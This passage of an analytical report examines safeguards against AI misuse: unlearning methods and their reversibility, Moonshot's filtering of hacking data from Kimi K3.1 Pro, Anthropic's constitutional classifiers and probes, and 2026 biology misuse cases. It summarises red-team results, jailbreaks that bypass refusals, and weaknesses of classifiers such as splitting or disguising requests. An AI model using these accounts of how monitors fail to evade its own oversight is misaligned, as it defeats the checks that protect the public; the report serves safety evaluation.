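The WMDP paper also reported that fine-tuning an edited model on the hacking text restored its cybersecurity score, which suggests that RMU had not erased the knowledge. The team acknowledged that RMU perhaps obscures knowledge more than it removes it.

Deeb and Roger precisely defined the difference between erasing knowledge and suppressing it. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Unlearning has erased this fact if, apart from random variation, the edited parameters would be the same had the true answer been 1949. Formally, $I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$, where $Y$ is the correct answer, $\theta$ the original parameters, $U$ the unlearning process and $I$ the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.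 If the fact is only suppressed, the parameters still contain the answer but the model does not give it.

To test whether unlearning removes knowledge or only hides it, Deeb and Roger trained edited models further on data that contained none of the tested facts and little from which anyone could infer them. Any correct answers the models regained, beyond lucky guesses, must have come from knowledge still in the parameters. For RMU and two other methods, accuracy returned to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same training. This ratio counts lucky guesses, so it overstates the recovery a little. For example, on questions with four answer choices, a fall in accuracy from 60% to 53% gives a ratio of 88% but removes a fifth of the margin above chance (25%). Even so, most of the knowledge was still there. Unlearning more aggressively did not help much. On a set of historical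 dates, RMU left the answers recoverable even at settings that ruined the model's general ability.

The exception was a set of invented birthdays that the researchers had taught the model shortly beforehand. Two of the three methods removed these fairly well, with recovery below 35%. Tests that teach a model new facts and then remove them may therefore make unlearning look more robust than it is for knowledge from the original training.

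A 2024 research note, *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow*, examined the internals of the edited Zephyr-7B. An intervention that taught the model nothing new recovered about 71% of the lost biology score and 45% of the lost cybersecurity score. The note concludes that RMU has a shallow effect, which floods the model with noise, and a deeper effect that remains when the noise is removed. The knowledge behind the rest of the lost scores may still be in the model, since a different intervention might recover it.

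A WMDP co-author replied that the paper had focused on hosted models, where a provider can apply unlearning after customers fine-tune a model and before it is deployed. The co-author also questioned whether RMU should still count as unlearning and suggested that "circuit breaking", the name of a later method built on RMU, might be a better description.

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) shows that a model can score low on a test of hazardous knowledge without having any of that knowledge erased. Its method redirects activations while the model runs and never changes the parameters. Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity score still fell from 43.1% to 26.5%, slightly lower than with RMU, and its MMLU score dropped by less than a point.

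### Distilling a fresh model, or planning the removal in advance

If the knowledge stays in the old parameters, one solution is to train a new model with random parameters. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) first took a model that knew the unwanted material and trained it to match the outputs of one that had never seen it. The trained model matched those outputs almost perfectly but still relearned the material much faster than the model it imitated, which shows that changing a model's behaviour is not enough. A new model with random parameters, trained on the same outputs, learned the material about as slowly as the model that had never seen it.

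This second procedure is distillation, in which a "student" model learns to reproduce a "teacher" model's outputs. If developers distil a model after unlearning, the student learns the teacher's visible behaviour but little of the knowledge that unlearning suppressed. Lee and colleagues also developed UNDO, a version that needs less computation. It partly overwrites the edited model's parameters with random noise, then repairs the damage by distillation. Adding more noise makes the removal harder to reverse but increases the computation needed for the repair. In tests that removed Korean from a small bilingual model, and multiplication and division from another, the strongest setting matched retraining on perfectly filtered data, while using 60–80% of the computation and needing labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

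The method therefore mainly saves labelling. It still takes 60–80% of the compute needed for retraining, so it loses much of the compute saving that made unlearning attractive, unless the developer was going to distil the model anyway, as many do to make smaller versions. The results on WMDP were also weaker. UNDO slowed relearning in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, but lowered its MMLU score by an average of 4.88%, and other methods had a similar trade-off between the two. Lee and colleagues think they distilled too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original training.

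Another approach trains the model from the start so that hazardous knowledge can be removed later. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) introduced the idea of confining an ability to one part of the network, and *Beyond Data Filtering* refined it. Text labelled as hazardous updates only a reserved set of parameters. Those parameters are switched off while the model learns from text labelled as safe, and text without a clear label updates all parameters. Knowledge from hazardous text that the labelling missed tends to end up in the reserved parameters too, so erasing them also removes that knowledge.

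In a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, restoring the biology knowledge that the method removed took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning, compared with 13 million after RMU. Models trained on filtered data needed 85 to 92 million, a larger advantage over RMU than Rathi and Radford found for document filtering. The method made training about 6% less efficient. It cannot be used on a model whose developer did not plan for it, but a single training run produces both a complete model and one without the removed knowledge.

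Researchers have also kept trying to make direct editing permanent. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) reports a clear improvement over earlier methods, but *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) still describes unlearned knowledge as often recoverable. In November 2026, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) presented a method that beats RMU on WMDP in tests on Zephyr-7B, one of the models in the original 2024 experiments, and the smaller Phi-1.5B. How these techniques would work on a model hundreds of times larger is mostly guesswork. *K-Bench* (2026) compares thirteen unlearning methods in models that work as agents, which is closer to current use. It notes that researchers who edit parameters usually treat a model's answers to test questions as sufficient evidence of what it still knows.

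### Abilities built from harmless facts

Even if unlearning erases hazardous knowledge perfectly, a model might still work it out, just as it might work out what it never read. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Barez and colleagues argue that dangerous abilities can come from combining pieces of seemingly harmless knowledge. For example, the formulas of toxic molecules can be derived from school chemistry, which few people would want to remove from a model. Barez and colleagues accept that some data are harmful enough in themselves to remove, but think most of the risk lies elsewhere. A user may already have a recipe and need only an explanation of one confusing step, which is a form of planning uplift that a list of facts to delete does not cover.

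Removing hazardous knowledge can also hurt defenders. Barez and colleagues warn that a model without detailed knowledge of security flaws may fail to notice and avoid them in new situations.

A safeguard can still be useful without making misuse impossible. Deeb and Roger concede that safety may not require erasing information, and that making it hard enough to reach could be sufficient. Rebuilding an ability also takes competence from the model or the user, and the small models that Zhao and colleagues tested often failed to do it without hints.

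One advantage of suppression over erasure is that a method that disrupts the model's processing whenever the subject comes up can also stop it from using text on that subject pasted into the prompt. Circuit breaking did this in the Deep Ignorance models.

The extra effort for attackers matters most on a hosted model, where each of them has to recover the knowledge through prompts. With an open-weight model, one skilled person can restore the knowledge and publish the result, and other attackers then only have to download it.

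## Filtering hacking data from an open-weight model: Kimi K3.1 Pro

WMDP's multiple-choice questions can show that a model has lost facts about hacking, but an attacker also has to find a flaw in a program, write an exploit (code that uses the flaw to make the program do something its makers never intended) and keep correcting that code until it works. An agent that does all this provides execution uplift. In October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI tried to reduce this ability in its newest model before releasing the weights. It used data filtering, which is mainly a safeguard against knowledge uplift.

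Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July. Both have 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the Deep Ignorance models.

### What the earlier Kimi K3 could do

The best baseline comes from AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They tested K3 in July, shortly before Moonshot published the model's weights, and called the results preliminary (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026).

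One test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It scores how far a model gets towards a complete exploit for each of 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at hacking the month before, which scored 24%. The top US models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). K3 never reached arbitrary code execution, while the leading models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

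The second test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the leading US models to step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The two institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own, once someone had directed it to and given it a way in. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately left a route open.

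K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of task, so its lower scores reflect its ability rather than refusals. The institutes had switched off the providers' outer safeguards for the US models to measure those models' full ability.

### The material Moonshot took out

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more post-training, the training that follows a model's first long pass over text. Most of the emphasis is on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted tasks in hundreds of subjects and was rewarded when it succeeded. As the company scaled up this training, the model also got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws.

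*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest account of what Moonshot did about this. The company traced the improvement to security tasks in the reinforcement learning and to security material scattered through the general data for mid-training, an intermediate stage in which a model reads more selected text. Maier writes that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose, but this understates the role of training, which rewarded the model for solving security tasks.

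Moonshot removed both the hacking text and the hacking tasks from the training data for the open-weight release, but kept ordinary coding work, such as writing and debugging programs. Removing the tasks matters because a model can learn a skill through trial and reward without reading any document about it. The Deep Ignorance filter screened only text.

It is hard to judge how thorough the removal was because, as Maier notes, the announcement gives no information about the training data or the amount of computation. The filter also seems to have been applied late. K3.1 Pro starts from K3, so filtering the later training data would not erase whatever K3 had already learned about security.

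### Twice as many failures

To measure the effect, Moonshot trained two versions of the model by the same recipe, one with the security material and one without it. It tested both on xdev-bench-hard, an unpublished internal benchmark. *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса* (Antipov, 2026) lists the targets, which include real flaws in the Linux kernel, the programming platform Node.js and the mail server Exim. The model receives the source code, the finished program and a short hint. It must then write an exploit that runs arbitrary code in an isolated environment and retrieves a hidden string as proof. It has up to three attempts, with no tight limit on time or the length of its output.

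Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also reports Moonshot's scores for K3 and a rival open-weight model from DeepSeek.

| Model | Solved | Not solved | Tasks solved, if there were 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, filtered (the released version) | 81.0% | 19.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 14.3% | 18 |
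| Kimi K3.1 Pro, unfiltered | 90.5% | 9.5% | 19 |

The last column is inferred from the percentages. All four fit a test with 21 tasks, and no smaller number of tasks fits. If Moonshot used 21, the filtered model solved two fewer tasks, and two equally capable models could easily differ by that much by chance. A multiple such as 42 would also fit, but a gap of four tasks would still be weak evidence. The filter plausibly lowered the model's score, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

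Taken at face value, the filter lowered the success rate by about a tenth and doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19.0%. How much the doubling hinders an attacker depends mostly on whether the attacker can try again. Suppose, as a simplification, that every attempt has the same independent chance of success, $p$. The chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is then

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves 90.5% of tasks within three attempts has a $p$ of about 54%, and one that solves 81.0% has a $p$ of about 42%. The filtered model reaches 89% with a fourth attempt and 94% with a fifth, so an attacker can make up for the filter with one or two more attempts per target. The extra attempts are usually a small burden, because an attacker can develop an exploit on a private copy of the software, where a failure uses computing time but alerts nobody.

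Real flaws vary in difficulty, and some may be beyond the filtered model however often it tries. In that case, the filter has put twice as many targets out of reach. This would hinder an attacker who needs a way into one particular program, but one who is happy with any victim can move on to the next flaw. The filter would help most against an attack that needs several successes in a row and ends at the first failure, perhaps because a failure warns the defenders. If an attack had five steps, each as hard as a task on this test, the chance of completing it would fall from about 61% to 35%.

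As Antipov points out, Moonshot chose and prepared the tasks behind the 81% figure, and the model started each one with a hint and the vulnerable code. The figure therefore does not mean that the model can break into eight programs out of ten. Success also depends heavily on the targets. K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks but never reached arbitrary code execution in V8.

### Why a skill is harder to filter than a fact

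The filter's effect looks small compared with that of the rest of the training. The score on Moonshot's test rose by 57 points from K3 to the unfiltered K3.1 Pro, and by 48 points when the security material was filtered out. About five-sixths of the improvement therefore came from something the filter didn't remove, most likely general programming skill.

A fact about a pathogen may appear in only a few papers, but writing an exploit draws on abilities that a model also uses in ordinary coding: reading unfamiliar code, predicting what a program will do with unexpected input, working out why an attempt failed and keeping track of a long task. A developer cannot remove these abilities without ruining the model for its customers. Moonshot's filtering left them in place, just as hiding the stout recipes in the brewing example leaves the skills of someone who has already brewed a hundred pale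 ales.

Programs also give immediate feedback, so a model that has learned only part of a technique can run its code, read the error and try again. Moonshot's test supplies much of the relevant information at the start, like the open-book test in *Deep Ignorance*, where filtering made little difference. O'Brien later criticized filtering for doing little about planning and execution. If that is right, filtering should make little difference in Moonshot's test too.

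Outside tests of K3 also suggest that hacking ability depends more on skill than on knowledge. The security company Irregular ran the model on its own machines for *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. K3 was the first open-weight model the company had tested to complete a scenario in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks on which every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025. In the tasks it did well on, K3 adapted known techniques to new conditions, built its own tools and diagnosed its own mistakes. It completed nothing in a harder suite of open-ended research on real targets. Irregular attributed the strongest closed models' lead more to their greater reliability over long tasks than to their knowledge of security. Moonshot gave K3.1 Pro long, varied practice at coding, which is a natural way to gain that reliability.

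There is some evidence, however, that a shortage of examples can hold back a model's ability to write exploits, at least for a while. In July, K3 coded about as well as leading Western models but was far worse at writing exploits, which should not happen if one skill simply follows from the other. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives a possible reason: K3 may have learned partly from Claude's answers. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would contain few examples of exploits. But it is unproven that Moonshot trained on Claude's answers, and the filtered K3.1 Pro later overcame most of the weakness.

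Incomplete filtering could also explain the small effect. If a good deal of security material remained in the coding data, or if K3 had learned enough of it earlier, the result would be stronger evidence about this particular removal than about skills in general. A model trained from scratch without security material would be a much better test, but extremely expensive at this scale.

### What outsiders have measured

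The evaluation firm Artificial Analysis tested the hosted version of K3.1 Pro at its launch. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that the model scored 95% on the security benchmark CyberGym-E2E-AA, up from 58% for K3, and 64% on the firm's broader Cyber Index, up from 41%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding agents, the score rose from 13% to 67%. Scores on difficult questions rose much less, from 47% to 52% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 23% to 25% on a physics test. The filtered model was far better at hacking than K3 in these tests, but they cannot isolate the filter's effect because Artificial Analysis had no unfiltered version to compare.

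Moonshot AI promised the weights by 4 November, and anyone can now download them from its *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. On 9 November the research organisation FAR.AI published a test of the model's refusals, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026). The model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but with up to 99.4% once the researchers had bypassed its safeguards. An attacker who has the weights can therefore use whatever hacking skill survived the filter.

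No outside group appears to have repeated the comparison with and without the security data, or measured how much fine-tuning it would take to restore the lost capability. Antipov says it is unknown how hard this would be. Fine-tuning a model of this size takes expensive hardware, which rules out most individuals. By Moonshot's own figures, though, an attacker would need to recover only 9.5 points, and training on new security tasks could push the model past the unfiltered version.

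### The argument over releasing the weights

Moonshot defends the release by saying it does not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It says K3.1 Pro meets this standard because the model is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The company also expects defenders to benefit. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports Moonshot's argument that open models let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review. An organisation can do this on its own machines, without sending its code to an AI company. Moonshot wants the capability to spread gradually so that defenders have time to find and repair flaws.

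Maier takes this argument seriously and praises Moonshot for publishing a comparison that other developers could be asked to match. But Maier objects that the evidence for the principle comes from an internal test that nobody else can check, and that 81% is a high score for a model anyone can download. Constantin points out that Moonshot cannot recall downloaded files if it has misjudged the risk.

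Choosing which frontier to compare against is also difficult, because uplift depends on what else an attacker could use. The strongest closed models are not freely available for hacking, because their public versions run with the safeguards that UK AISI and CAISI had to switch off for their tests. An open-weight model can therefore be weaker than all of them and still be the best model an attacker can use without restriction.

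By that standard, K3.1 Pro should be compared with other open-weight models, and the evidence on how it compares is mixed. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash did better than K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's test, which would mean that releasing K3.1 Pro gave attackers little they didn't already have. But K3.1 Pro scored higher on Artificial Analysis's Cyber Index, with 64% against 57% for a V4.1-Flash version from October.

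## Classifiers that read the conversation: Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

The provider of a hosted model can run classifiers on every conversation, but nobody can enforce this on downloaded copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic calls its version constitutional classifiers, and built them mainly to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Anthropic began with classifiers because trained refusals were weak. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals alone stopped only 14% of thousands of automated attacks. The researchers worried most about universal jailbreaks, single methods that get past a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a subject. A novice trying to make a weapon needs many detailed answers and cannot tell right ones from wrong ones, so an occasional answer is not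 much use, but a universal jailbreak would let the novice get answers to nearly every question.

### From written rules to a trained classifier

The "constitution" is a list of rules, written in ordinary language, for what kinds of content to allow and block. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, allow listing common medicines and explaining school chemistry, but block content about acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals and scaling up their production. Without the list of allowed content, the classifier would block far too much.

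Anthropic turns these rules into training examples. A language model without refusal training writes questions in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Anthropic then translates and rewords the examples or disguises them with known jailbreak techniques, and a language model invents new attacks. Anthropic also adds harmless conversations collected from contractors. To cover a new danger, the company can rewrite the rules and generate new examples without gathering real conversations about weapons.

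The first version trained two classifiers on these examples, each of them a fine-tuned language model:

1. The input classifier reads the user's whole prompt and can block it before the model answers.
2. The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it. After each token, it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it cuts the answer off once the estimate passes a threshold.

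Checking token by token lets users watch an answer appear instead of waiting for the provider to approve it. But the classifier can't take back words it has already let through, so it has to recognise a harmful answer early. Training therefore compares the classifier's estimate at every token with the label for the whole answer.

The input classifier also screens any document a user pastes into the prompt, and the output classifier screens the model's response. This covers the main gap in data filtering.

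### Ten questions and 4,700 hours

Anthropic tested a prototype by red teaming, which means having people try to break a system to find its weaknesses. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The testers had to get answers to ten questions about the four kinds of weapon. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). A language model graded the answers by how much they had in common with those of an unrestricted Claude.

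None of the 113 reports that testers submitted contained answers to all ten questions with even half of the unrestricted model's detail. Nine contained answers to more than six questions at that standard. At full detail, the most successful tester got six answers across all attempts combined. One report had looked like a universal jailbreak, but the researchers traced it to a fault in how they had deployed the system. They also replayed a sample of the testers' prompts against different combinations of safeguards. About 14% succeeded against refusal training alone, 2% with the input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers.

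The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A system that refuses so many requests should be hard to break, so the exercise is weak evidence about any product that people would want to use.

Anthropic then built classifiers that needed less computation, using a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and a much longer list of allowed content, and tested them on chemical weapons. They blocked 95% of 5,681 automated attacks of kinds not in the training examples. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations), and they added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. Refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions. When the team applied the same method to all four kinds of weapon, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic. The best evidence of resistance to human attackers therefore came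 from a different system than the low refusal rate.

Sharma and colleagues also made a rough estimate of how much partial protection helps. They assumed that an attacker has to complete a series of steps and has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each one, which matches the best tester's result. If every step required a detailed answer, the chance of getting through ten steps would be $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. Their own calculation also allows for partial answers, and they still estimate that uplift falls by orders of magnitude when a process has many steps. But they call the model illustrative. Real attackers can look up a missing answer elsewhere, and the steps of a real project are neither independent nor equally hard.

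### Reading question and answer together

The first version's output classifier read only the answer. Further testing showed that this was a weakness, because an answer can look harmless without the question that prompted it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) replaced the input and output classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that reads the answer in the context of the question, again while the model is writing. This about halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses, but it used 50% more compute than the two classifiers because a larger model had to read every answer.

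The team reduced the compute needed by dividing the work into two stages. A classifier that uses little compute screens everything, and a more accurate one checks only the conversations the first flags as suspicious. Many false positives are acceptable in the first stage because it doesn't refuse anything by itself.

In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe. The probe takes Claude's activations, the internal numbers that RMU scrambles, multiplies them by fixed weights and adds them up:

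$$z_t = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{a}_t + b$$

Here $\mathbf{a}_t$ is the list of activations from all layers at token $t$, and training sets the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$. A higher $z_t$ means the conversation looks more harmful. Claude already computes the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. The team estimates that, for a medium-sized open model, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

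A single odd token can produce a high score, so the system averages scores over neighbouring tokens. Each training example has one label for the whole conversation, so a probe trained equally on every token would learn to treat the innocent opening of a harmful conversation as suspicious. The researchers instead gave most weight to the tokens where the probe's score was highest, which let it rate the opening as harmless until something harmful appeared. Of about 7,000 attacks recorded from earlier testers, roughly 1.4% got past a probe that used every layer. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

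When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Combining the probe's score with the classifier's worked better than using either alone. Their mistakes were also less alike than those of two separate classifiers, so one could more often catch what the other missed.

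Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems by their number of high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got at least half the detail the unrestricted model gave on more than five of eight questions.

| System | Attempts by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (first row = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
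| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages, without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found a universal jailbreak. The refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, during which the system scored conversations without acting on the scores. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage.

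The clearest improvement is the reduction in computation. The final system needs about a fortieth as much as the single exchange classifier. If the older pair of classifiers added roughly the 23.7% that Anthropic measured in 2025, the new system would add less than 1% to the computation needed to run the model. The refusal rate also fell, to 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% from 2025, but the 0.073% that they measured for the older design is a closer comparison and shows a smaller improvement.

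The evidence for better protection comes from very few cases. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The difference between the final system and the two before it could easily be due to chance, and the tests also varied in their questions and payments. Determined testers have found failures in every version, and Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports one universal jailbreak in a bug bounty on the first version.

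Getting past a classifier can also make the model less useful to an attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions while using two methods that had worked against the older design. Its score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one method and to 32.3% with the other. The gap between those two scores suggests that someone could find a method that reduces performance less.

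### Biology safeguards in late 2026

Anthropic now offers its strongest model in two forms, Fable and Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), both are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes a similar division, with additional safeguards that prevent Fable from doing certain biology tasks.

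Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) is the fullest public account of how the biology classifiers now work. When a classifier fires on Fable 5, the system passes the request to Opus 5, a less capable model, instead of refusing it. At launch, the system sent almost all biology questions to Opus 5, because Anthropic did not yet have a more precise classifier and judged that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift.

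Anthropic then rewrote the constitution, describing harmless uses in detail, and retrained the classifier on new examples. The update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, mostly on everyday questions about health and education. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, as do some that are very probably harmless, because Anthropic deliberately keeps a safety margin. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally flags harmful and dual-use research, but doesn't report what share it catches, so outsiders can't measure any loss of protection.

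OpenAI also uses more than one stage. According to Cunningham and colleagues, as of 2025 a fast classifier first decides whether content concerns biology, and whatever it flags goes through checks that use more compute. In its newest system card, published on 17 November 2026, OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol "High" for biological and chemical capability, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

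An outside test by SecureBio gives some evidence of what OpenAI's classifiers add. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compares versions of the model with different safeguards switched on. On a benchmark of requests for help with evading screening, an early version without the separate biology classifiers rarely refused, while every version with the full production safeguards refused every time. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers. The classifiers had apparently compensated for a failure in refusal training that might otherwise have reached users. However, this was only one task, and refusals on a fixed benchmark do not show how well the system would resist someone trying to break it.

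### Judging content and judging purpose

Constitutional classifiers come closer to judging content than purpose, unlike the intent classifiers paired with planning uplift at the start of this report. Their rules specify subjects and kinds of detail, and their training labels record whether an exchange contains something on the blocked list. If a vaccine developer and an attacker asked the same question about growing a virus in the same words, the classifier would give both the same score.

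A user's purpose affects the classifier's score only when the conversation reveals it. A user may state a wish to hurt people, or may disguise a question in a way that an honest user would have little reason to, and the training examples include many such disguises. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Splitting a request into parts also leaves less to judge in each one.

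A classifier can block much planning help, as well as facts, by judging content alone. Someone whose experiment has failed has to describe the material, the method and what went wrong, and a useful reply has to be just as specific, so both contain the technical detail that the rules cover. In the brewing example, an inspector who stops any letter between a customer and an adviser that mentions fermentation would stop the question about the brew that stopped bubbling on the third day as surely as a request for a recipe.

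A classifier can block a request to acquire a restricted chemical because the chemical is on its list. It has almost nothing to recognise in a question about how to fit two weeks of evening work around a job, what a spare room costs to heat or where to buy ordinary laboratory equipment, because general planning of this kind looks the same whatever the project is. Rules broad enough to block these questions would also block routine requests from laboratory managers. The red-teaming exercises did not measure this gap, since their questions were about technical information and the graders scored technical detail.

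The gap probably matters less for novices than its size suggests. Any chatbot, including an open-weight model with no safeguards, can draw up a budget, so this help adds little to what an attacker already has. Many novices in the Active Site trial had trouble choosing DNA pieces. That choice is technical, and a conversation about it would be full of terms that a classifier can detect. For the biology trials described earlier, a content classifier therefore covers much of the planning help that novices most needed. Repeating Anthropic's trial of weapon-acquisition plans with the classifiers switched on would test this directly.

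It is less certain how well the classifiers would block help with execution. Sharma and colleagues tested a chatbot that answered set questions, and they note that this doesn't show how well the classifiers would work in other settings. An agent may do much of its work in steps that contain little biology.

### A hundred false alarms for each real one

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose 1 conversation in 100,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. These figures are invented, though the two error rates are of the same order as Anthropic's measurements.

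Among 100,000 conversations, the classifier will flag the single harmful one with a probability of 95%. It will also flag about 100 of the 99,999 harmless ones. The chance that any given flag is correct is

$$P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{flag}) = \frac{0.95\times 0.00001}{0.95\times 0.00001 + 0.001\times 0.99999} \approx 0.0094$$

So fewer than 1 flag in 100 is correct. Raising the catch rate to 100% would hardly change this, because nearly all the flags come from the huge number of harmless conversations. Halving the false-positive rate to 0.05% would double the share of correct flags, but only to about 2%.

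This is tolerable for blocking. The provider can justify withholding an answer if doing so causes little harm compared with the harm it might prevent, even without believing that the flagged user is dangerous. In the example, 999 of every 1,000 harmless conversations continue undisturbed. Sending the request to a weaker model, as Anthropic does, makes a mistake even less harmful and a wider safety margin easier to justify.

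Human review is much harder to sustain. On a service with ten million conversations a day, the classifier would flag about 10,100 conversations, 95 of them correctly. At five minutes each, reading them would take about 840 hours, or a full working day for 105 people. Banning every flagged account would be worse, since it would shut out about 105 harmless users for each attacker.

A second automatic check can make review practical. If it kept 95% of the correct flags and cleared 99% of the false ones, reviewers would see 90 harmful conversations and 100 harmless ones a day. That calculation assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely when both respond to the same subject matter. Pairing a classifier with a probe should help, because their mistakes were found to be less correlated than those of two classifiers.

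False positives are also spread unevenly across topics. If 1% of all conversations concerned biology and every false flag fell among them, an overall rate of 0.1% would mean the classifier flagged one biology conversation in ten. A working virologist's account would collect repeated flags too, so a provider could not rely on them to identify attackers.

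## Research whose purpose could not be told: five biology cases of 2026

In 2026 Anthropic found working scientists using Claude for research that could serve either medicine or weapons, and it could not tell which they intended. Its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, describes five such cases. As far as the company knows, no private firm had previously published evidence that customers might be using its products to develop biological weapons.

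In all five cases, people got around the controls that block access to Claude from countries Anthropic does not serve. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, lists China, Russia, Iran and North Korea among those countries. Anthropic did not name the scientists, their institutions or their countries, and says it is not claiming that any of the scientists intended harm.

### What the scientists wanted from Claude

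The case that looked most alarming began in May 2026, when a biology classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application. The application proposed gain-of-function research on a mosquito-borne virus, meaning work that would give the virus a new or stronger property. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. Although the classifier had blocked every related exchange, this combination worried Anthropic enough to investigate further.

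Anthropic found that the requests came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions. The platform's developers disguised its users' locations and sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to shut down the relay networks, and alerted governments and other AI companies. The operator was back within days. Claude later helped edit write-ups of the same research, so Anthropic infers that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal. Gounder points out that Anthropic did not say which competitor's model received the requests or whether it answered them.

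In the same month Anthropic discovered a researcher who had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The plans were at an early stage, but the data suggested that the research group probably had samples of the virus. The researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic credits the classifiers on its stronger models with keeping the researcher on these two, and judges the uplift limited and "primarily clerical". That seems to understate Claude's role, since it also helped design the study and decide which experiments mattered most. Anthropic had no comparison with what the researcher would have done without Claude.

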